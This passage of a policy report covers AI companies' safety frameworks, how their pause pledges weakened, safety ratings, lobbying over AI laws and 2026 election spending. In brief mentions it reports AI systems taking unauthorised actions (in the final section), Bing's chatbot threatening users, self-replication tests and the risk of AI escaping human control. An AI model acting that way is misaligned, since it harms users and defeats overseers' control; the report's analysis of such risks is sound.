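Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the twelve frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and gave a company less credit for writing that it "may" do something than that it "will".

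Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. The median was 18 per cent and Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8. No company reached 50 per cent in any of the four groups.

Stelling and colleagues found that companies rarely put a number on the risk they would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm fairly precisely, as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state how likely such harm would have to be before it stopped. Aircraft designers, by contrast, work to a limit of less than one plane-destroying failure per billion flight hours. None of the twelve AI companies committed to a proper process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed, or promised to let outside testers publish their findings without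 interference. Seven had nothing on internal audit.

The scores are low partly because the criteria call for practices that aviation built up over decades, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop them. To see what was already feasible, Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company had earned on each criterion and combined them. A company that copied all these best practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where the combined best was 75 per cent and the median only 20. That makes sense, because a company can set up a risk committee like a bank's, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the chance that an AI system escapes human control.

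The 54 per cent figure may overstate what the leading developers could easily adopt. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered the leaders in AI capability. A company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a great deal because it won't have to act on the promise soon. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

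The study's larger limitation is that it scored documents, not conduct. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although the company had promised in its framework to share the results. Its draft framework had contained specific thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final framework, published the next month, left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues note both facts, which are better evidence of how well xAI kept its promises than its score of 16 per cent.

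### How the pause pledges weakened

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" promises to pause on their own if a model approached certain limits, according to the Future of Life Institute. They did so at different times and to different degrees.

| Company | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if the risk left after safeguards is "medium" or lower | April 2025: may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
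| Google DeepMind | February 2025: no exception for what rivals do | September 2025: may justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with rivals |
| Meta | May 2024, in Seoul: no model whose risks it cannot keep below its threshold | February 2025: stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario |
| Anthropic | May 2025: no training or release of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | February 2026: delay in some situations that depend on competitors |

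OpenAI promised to use its exception only after confirming that a rival had really changed the level of risk, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. It still commits to halting development of a model at its highest danger level until it has suitable safeguards, although its leadership can accept whatever risk remains once those safeguards are in place.

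Google DeepMind gave less explanation for its changes. Its 2025 revision, which it described as balancing safety with innovation, also made other commitments less precise. The earlier version defined one threshold as AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice the pace of 2020–2024. The new version refers only to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three councils that oversaw the framework with "appropriate governance function". These edits may not have changed what happens inside the company, but outsiders can no longer check as much of it.

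Meta's framework included the exception from the start, so the weakening came between the company's promise in Seoul and the framework it wrote nine months later. If another company's model already makes an attack possible, Meta's model does not "uniquely" enable it, and the duty to stop does not apply. The argument for this wording is that withholding something people can get elsewhere prevents little harm.

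Anthropic's change drew the most attention because its promise had been the plainest. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had been a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline the same day, but the military dispute concerned Anthropic's terms of use, which are separate from this policy.

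Anthropic defended dropping its promise to pause by arguing that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

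The change was less sudden than some headlines suggested. The 2025 version already had an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. An Anthropic employee pointed to this kind of language in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and added that the company had always been able to revise the policy. That is accurate but an awkward defence, because it means the original pledge was weaker than most readers had thought.

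The new policy did add some transparency and accountability, which Anthropic (2026) emphasised in announcing it. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If an outside expert reviews a report, the reviewer may publish criticism of Anthropic, subject to confidentiality. This is close to the freedom that Stelling and colleagues had found in none of the twelve frameworks. The protections against basic chemical and biological weapons also remain in force whatever competitors do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, says that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Given those protections, he goes too far if he means every threshold, but his complaint fits the highest threshold better.

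Anthropic kept revising the policy. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which did not commit it to pausing. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a new threshold for novel weapons. In February the test had been whether a model could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model had to be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is harder to reach. But the policy also lowered the level of damage required, from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse, which makes the threshold easier to reach. The net effect isn't obvious. Anthropic said it made the change to describe the danger more accurately.

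### Promises that depend on competitors

In its policy, Anthropic now promises a delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, is being careful, it will be at least as careful as they are and delay if necessary.

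That leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation that people who worry about an AI race have in mind. In such a race, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any affordable safety measure a competitor adopts, but does not promise to wait until it has done so.

A promise to be careful if the others are careful is a reasonable strategy in a Stag Hunt, but it needs information the companies do not have. Anthropic admits it will often be unable to tell which situation applies. Two cautious companies could each lack strong evidence about the other and go ahead without breaking their own policies.

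Clauses that measure risk against what rivals have already released can let risk build up with each release. Suppose every company may release a model as long as it adds no more than a tenth to the existing risk. The first release raises the risk from 1 to 1.1 and the second to 1.21. After ten releases it is about 2.6, although no company added more than a tenth. Stelling and colleagues warn that when one company lowers its standards, it lowers the baseline for everyone else. They also report the Frontier Model Forum's counterargument that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, and they suggest that companies may need to coordinate.

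GovAI preferred Anthropic's honesty about its constraints to a pledge it might not keep, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own pledges. The preference has some merit, because in the two-company example a cautious company with a fast rival earns less than it would by racing, and a pledge to accept that loss is hard to believe. Still, Anthropic had benefited from the pledge. Amodei said that responsible practices had helped it recruit staff. Anthropic withdrew the pledge while conceding that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused and the others continued, had not yet arisen. The public therefore never learned whether Anthropic would have kept it.

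### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 assessed the conduct of nine companies as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and governance. The institute gave the experts published material and the companies' answers to a survey, and averaged the experts' grades on the American university grading scale. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

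Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, in late 2025, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen and only Meta's had risen. As a group, the companies did worst on existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of extremely powerful AI, and the highest grade there was a D+. Reviewers accused the companies of "moving goalposts" over the weaker pause pledges.

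For companies covered by at least two of the three assessments, the results were as follows.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House promises, to December 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: frameworks, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
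| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead all three assessments. Because the assessors used different methods, this is some evidence that the differences between companies are real. But OpenAI's 83 per cent means that it had published something relevant to most of the White House promises, while its 33 per cent is a rating of its framework against nuclear and aviation practice. Neither figure is the share of its promises that OpenAI kept.

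The letter grades look more exact than they are. OpenAI averaged 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, and Anthropic averaged 2.66, just below the 2.7 for a B−. A single reviewer marking either company one step higher throughout would probably have raised its overall grade. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

Disclosure affects these grades too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four lowest-ranked companies, did not answer the survey. Careless companies may not bother with surveys, or answering one may give reviewers more to reward. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results, so its F may partly reflect secrecy.

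Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. That could make the grades harsher, especially on existential safety, which has no agreed standard. This potential bias matters less for the finding on pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises its practice of releasing model weights so that customers can add their own controls. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, since a developer cannot monitor how people use weights it has given away. But releasing weights doesn't explain why Mistral still lacked the full safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

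## How companies shaped AI laws, 2023 to November 2026

In July 2023, AI companies made promises to the White House and agreed to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. The industry had already been arguing for two months about whether there should be regulation and what it should be.

### The split of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency would set safety standards and could revoke the licences of developers that broke them, and independent auditors would check the models. Two weeks later Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety,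 a non-profit, published the statement. Hundreds of researchers also signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI.

Others in the industry thought this was nonsense, or a trick. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI, published an essay in June arguing that AI would save the world. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, an opinion piece, notes that he has also called "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" the enemy. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed the idea that AI would threaten humanity. In October he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture AI regulation for their own benefit.

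OpenAI's lobbying in Europe does not fit that accusation well. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, a general law on AI that puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued in a paper it gave EU officials in September 2022 that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves, although customers could put them to high-risk uses. Time magazine made the paper public in June 2023. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark two days later.

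The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since someone can want licences for a few extremely powerful future systems and still object to treating every general-purpose model as dangerous. But Altman asked for strict rules in the United States, which was nowhere near passing any, while OpenAI was trying to narrow a law that the EU was about to pass.

### What capture means

LeCun was using an idea from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries seek benefits from the state, such as subsidies or limits on new competitors, and usually win them because the benefits go to a few while the costs are spread over many. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 a year each and earns five companies $10 million a year each. The public loses twice as much as the companies gain, but each company would willingly spend millions to keep the rule, and hardly any customer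 would bother to fight it over $1. In one test of the idea, Stigler looked at American truck weight limits in the 1930s and found that states tended to set looser limits where trucks were less of a threat to the railways.

Dickinson, a law professor, applies this theory to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) and quotes Stigler's conclusion that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". Dickinson argues that lawmakers know less about the technology than the companies do, so they ask the companies for help. The companies then recommend their own internal practices as the standard, which smaller rivals struggle to meet. Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to old general laws on fraud, negligence and contract.

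Later scholars broadened the idea of regulatory capture to include an industry getting rules weakened or prevented. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, neither lobbying that produces a good law nor a bad law written without industry influence counts as capture.

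Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
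|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which risks and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers or lending them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
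| Media capture | 7 | Shaping press coverage, which then influences officials |

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the kind of capture LeCun described, in which companies use AI rules against competitors. One of those three said regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, since few companies can pay that anyway.

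These are perceptions from a small, hand-picked group, and showing people a list probably makes them name more items from it. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured yet. The laws that followed allow a better test, because legislators published successive drafts and companies took positions on them.

### Europe's law and the code that Meta refused

European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

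Companies had tried to narrow these duties. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to raise the computing threshold, so that it covered fewer models, and to widen an exemption for open-source models, which anyone may download and change. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who had helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would have covered it. Here a new entrant, rather than an established company, was seeking special treatment.

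The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and campaign groups and published in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but those that don't sign have to prove compliance in some other way. The code resembles the private rules described earlier, which were made "in the shadow of" the state, but it has an actual law behind it.

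OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe.

Meta still had to meet the Act's duties after refusing to sign, but it avoided committing itself to one detailed interpretation of them that regulators could have held against it. Companies that signed accepted that risk in return for more predictable treatment.

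### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing such a catastrophe, and so would have put a pause pledge into law.

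OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the national government should regulate such risks, not one state. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described the bill as baseline requirements for a very narrow class of models and accused much of the industry of fighting it as hard as possible. Musk, whose xAI would have come under the bill, supported it.

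Anthropic asked for changes and got several. Legislators dropped a proposed new agency and limited the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before they caused harm. Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This support was lukewarm, but it was more than any other leading developer except xAI gave.

The changes make Anthropic's role hard to judge. A supporter of the bill could say that the changes removed the best tool for preventing a disaster, since a lawsuit afterward comes too late. Anthropic argued that regulators would not yet know which precautions to require, and that companies facing heavy liability would work them out themselves.

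Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, so it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

### How much evidence a law needs

Newsom also wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that lawmakers should not go beyond existing rules until they understood what risk AI adds to that of earlier computer systems.

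In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that waiting for evidence can stop it from appearing. The companies hold most of the information and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never issued a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and an unprecedented disaster produces no evidence until it happens.

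Casper and colleagues recommend treating *substantive* and *process* rules differently. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, for example by forbidding the release of a certain model. Process rules govern how it works, for example by requiring it to register models, assess risks or report accidents. In food law, a banned ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to pass process rules, which produce the missing information with little burden. They listed 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

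They also compare today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965 a doctor told Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", wording that could have appeared in a letter about SB 1047. The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because by 1965 the government's own experts had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas nobody in 2024 could point to a mass-casualty event caused by an AI model. Demanding proof is a delaying tactic only if the proof already exists or the people demanding it can keep others from obtaining it.

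The second condition did apply in part. Casper and colleagues found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta. A general note was later added saying that some authors had other affiliations. Still, the article asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, which is close to Casper and colleagues' position on substantive rules. Its authors also included the Princeton researcher Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI companies' claims.

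Dickinson's objection is harder to answer. He argues that nobody can gather the scattered knowledge needed to write good rules for a changing technology, and that a mistaken rule is hard to remove once it is law. This is a strong argument against telling developers which models to build, but a weaker one against making them report accidents, because a reporting rule does not depend on lawmakers predicting the future correctly. The general laws he prefers also need evidence, since someone who sues a developer for negligence has to find out what the developer knew.

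*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes two ways in which technology, including companies' own safety work, can reduce the burden of law. It can help a company avoid an existing rule, as when a firm processes data in a form that privacy law does not cover. It can also help a company shape future rules by persuading officials that a voluntary alternative is enough. The paper's examples of the second include evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities. A company that invents the tests becomes the authority on them, and can then argue that the science is too young for binding rules. Amodei made a version of this argument about SB 1047, writing that the "nascency" of such testing was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

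Yew and Judge show how safety work *could* hold off regulation, largely by analyzing what companies have said. They do not claim that the tests are useless or that companies run them in bad faith. Safety work can also help a law pass, because legislators can require every company to do what a few already do voluntarily. California did this a year after the veto.

### SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois

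After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended transparency. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, took that approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must report on each new one and notify the state of serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but it has no release ban or duty of reasonable care.

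Anthropic endorsed the bill, which mostly required what it already did. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or made a safety agreement with the national government. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators took this out in the final weeks. (California returned to the subject of AI auditors with new laws in September 2026.)

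SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The rule is roughly equivalent to the FTC's deception rule for website privacy policies, and it has a similar weakness. Each company still writes its own framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change with its reasons. The fine is also small, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. The fine alone would not deter a company that hoped to earn far more by releasing a model early.

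New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. Alex Bores, a Democrat and former software engineer, sponsored it in the state assembly. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Andreessen Horowitz fought it. Anthropic took no official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark worried that smaller companies could face multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations.

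Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53. The changes removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee the law. The law takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and said they would like a national standard. Illinois added its own rules with SB 315 in July 2026.

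In both California and New York, the substantive rule failed and the process rules survived. Casper and colleagues would see this as a reasonable first step. Anyone who thinks the main danger is a company releasing a model it knows to be unsafe would see it as a serious loss, because the two laws require the company to publish its plans but do not forbid the release.

### The attempts to override state laws

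Companies that disliked the state laws could also try to have the national government override them. In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws to a large budget bill. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged senators to keep it, according to press reports. In March OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws for companies that worked with the national government on safety. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, calling it too blunt.

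The usual case for preempting state AI laws is that a model is the same product in every state, so fifty sets of rules waste money, and start-ups can least afford the lawyers. Many people who want strict AI rules accept this, but in 2025 they objected that Congress was proposing to remove the state rules without replacing them. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support on these grounds, saying that "we can't block states from making laws" until Congress passes its own on children's safety and privacy (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, 2025). The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws.

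Supporters tried again that autumn, hoping to attach preemption to the yearly defence bill, and failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* cites a report that administration officials had also pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency. At about the same time, the administration was discussing government review of powerful models before release, an idea that some of its officials had mocked when the Biden administration pursued it.

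### Did large companies want rules to shut out rivals?

The table shows where the main participants stood. Andreessen Horowitz does not make models, so the European code did not apply to it.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code (2025) | Ban on state laws (2025) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then mildly in favour | Signed | Opposed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Had sought relief from state laws | Asked that EU or federal commitments count instead |
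| Google | Opposed | Signed, with reservations | Lobbied for it, according to press reports | No prominent position |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused | Lobbied for it, according to press reports | Called it a positive step after it passed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Not applicable | In favour | Criticised it |

Most large developers fought SB 1047. If they had wanted regulation as a barrier against competitors, they would have had reason to support the bill, because it was expensive to comply with and they already had safety staff. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but it says that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such barriers in recent decades. It adds that they have often used existing regulations to their advantage.

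The design of the laws also made them poor barriers to smaller competitors. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a start-up earning $20 million but 0.01 per cent for a company earning $20 billion, so a rule that applied to both would favour the larger one. SB 53 requires only developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework, so the start-up would avoid this cost, and a covered developer would spend less than 0.4 per cent of its revenue on it.

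There are exceptions. In the same letter that asked for relief from state laws, OpenAI urged the American government to ban models from DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese competitor, arguing that the Chinese state controls it. The security concern may be real, but a ban would also remove a rival. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits a subtler version of the theory. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. Two months before SB 53 passed, xAI had released Grok 4 without the safety report it had promised. Forcing a careless rival to publish such reports would help both Anthropic and the public, so the requirement does not meet Wei and colleagues' definition of capture.

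Dickinson's own example, California's 2018 privacy law, only partly supports Stigler's view. Legislators passed it quickly to head off a stricter ballot measure funded by a property developer, and lobbyists softened the text. Compliance then burdened small firms most, as Stigler would predict. But the large companies' main achievement was a weaker law, much as the factory in the earlier pollution example cut pollution just enough to stop a campaign.

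Accusations of regulatory capture can also be a lobbying tool. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate critics, including Andreessen and LeCun, whose accusations serve their own interests. Investors and companies that want no safety rules benefit if officials believe that every such rule is a plot by OpenAI.

The record therefore supports the broader meaning of capture better than the narrow one, but does not prove that capture happened. Companies opposed the strictest provisions, which were then dropped, but the companies may not have caused this, since Newsom and Hochul may have been persuaded by the arguments. If the release bans would have done more harm than good, dropping them served the public.

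Research on influence in general has the same difficulty. For *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news stories for signs of influence. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture and likened the industry's techniques to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The stories came from the weeks around major AI events, so they probably over-represent conflict. A news report that a company tried to influence a rule also cannot show whether the company succeeded.

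*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined comments on proposed federal rules, which leave a complete public record. American agencies must usually invite such comments before they issue a rule. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and extracted the sources that each cited. At equal length, business comments contained less evidence than other comments, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. If companies were swamping officials with technical material, business comments should have contained the most. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. However, the study did not cover private meetings, and its result is also what one would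 expect if companies were keeping their best information to themselves, as nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews suggested.

### Lobbyists, super PACs and the 2026 elections

Companies also spent much more on politics. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of Washington lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, 77 per cent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent roughly $3 million. Meta spent about $26 million that year on all issues, not only AI.

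In early 2024, donations and gifts came up as an important channel of influence in only four of Wei and colleagues' interviews. Donations became more important in August 2025 with the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. Its main backers are Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $25 million. Meta separately committed about $65 million to its own committees for state races.

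A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support candidates who want stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition formally keeps the company's money out of campaigns, but with its policy work funded, the movement can ask other donors to concentrate on elections. Anthropic helped finance one side of the dispute over its own regulation, as its rivals' leaders and investors did on the other. Its support for more rules makes its motives look better, but according to Stigler's theory, companies can seek regulation for their own benefit.

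The networks' first big contest was over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. On these figures, his side spent nearly twice as much, so money alone cannot explain his defeat.

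Winning that race hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to the network, distanced himself from the group in October. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and that the largest network was mostly backing candidates in safe seats.

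| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter rules |
| Prominent donors | Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman | Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The success rates in NDTV Profit's figures, about 85 and 59 per cent, mostly reflect which candidates each network chose, since a donor who backs candidates in safe seats will often win without affecting the result. Expensive bets on competitive races are better evidence of influence. Building the Future and American Mission, two committees linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.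 Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes her race as the super PACs' largest bet of the general election. Graham lost in a state that President Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two House candidates whom American Mission backed with more than $500,000, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost.

Public First's winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI regulation in Colorado's legislature, so two legislators behind state AI laws will sit in the next Congress. But Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that several Republicans backed by one of its committees lost, and that its successes owe something to a good year for Democrats, who took control of Congress. Voters were also turning against AI. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds said that it would do society more harm than good. Miller,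 Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin who won after campaigning against data centres.

Political spending did not reliably win candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who eventually supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for national "guardrails".

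Preventing a law takes fewer allies than passing one, which helps a network like Leading the Future that mainly wants to prevent them. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass the Senate without 60 votes. The 60-vote requirement also protects the state laws that the network wants to override, unless a later Congress puts preemption into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Republicans tried to do this in 2025.

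## Pauses and withheld releases at AI companies, April to December 2026

While the super PACs fought over whether Congress should regulate AI, several AI companies slowed down without waiting for it to act. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each held back a model, and Anthropic and OpenAI also interrupted some of their training. Some of these decisions followed incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, while others were based on test results or on precaution alone.

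### Claude Mythos Preview

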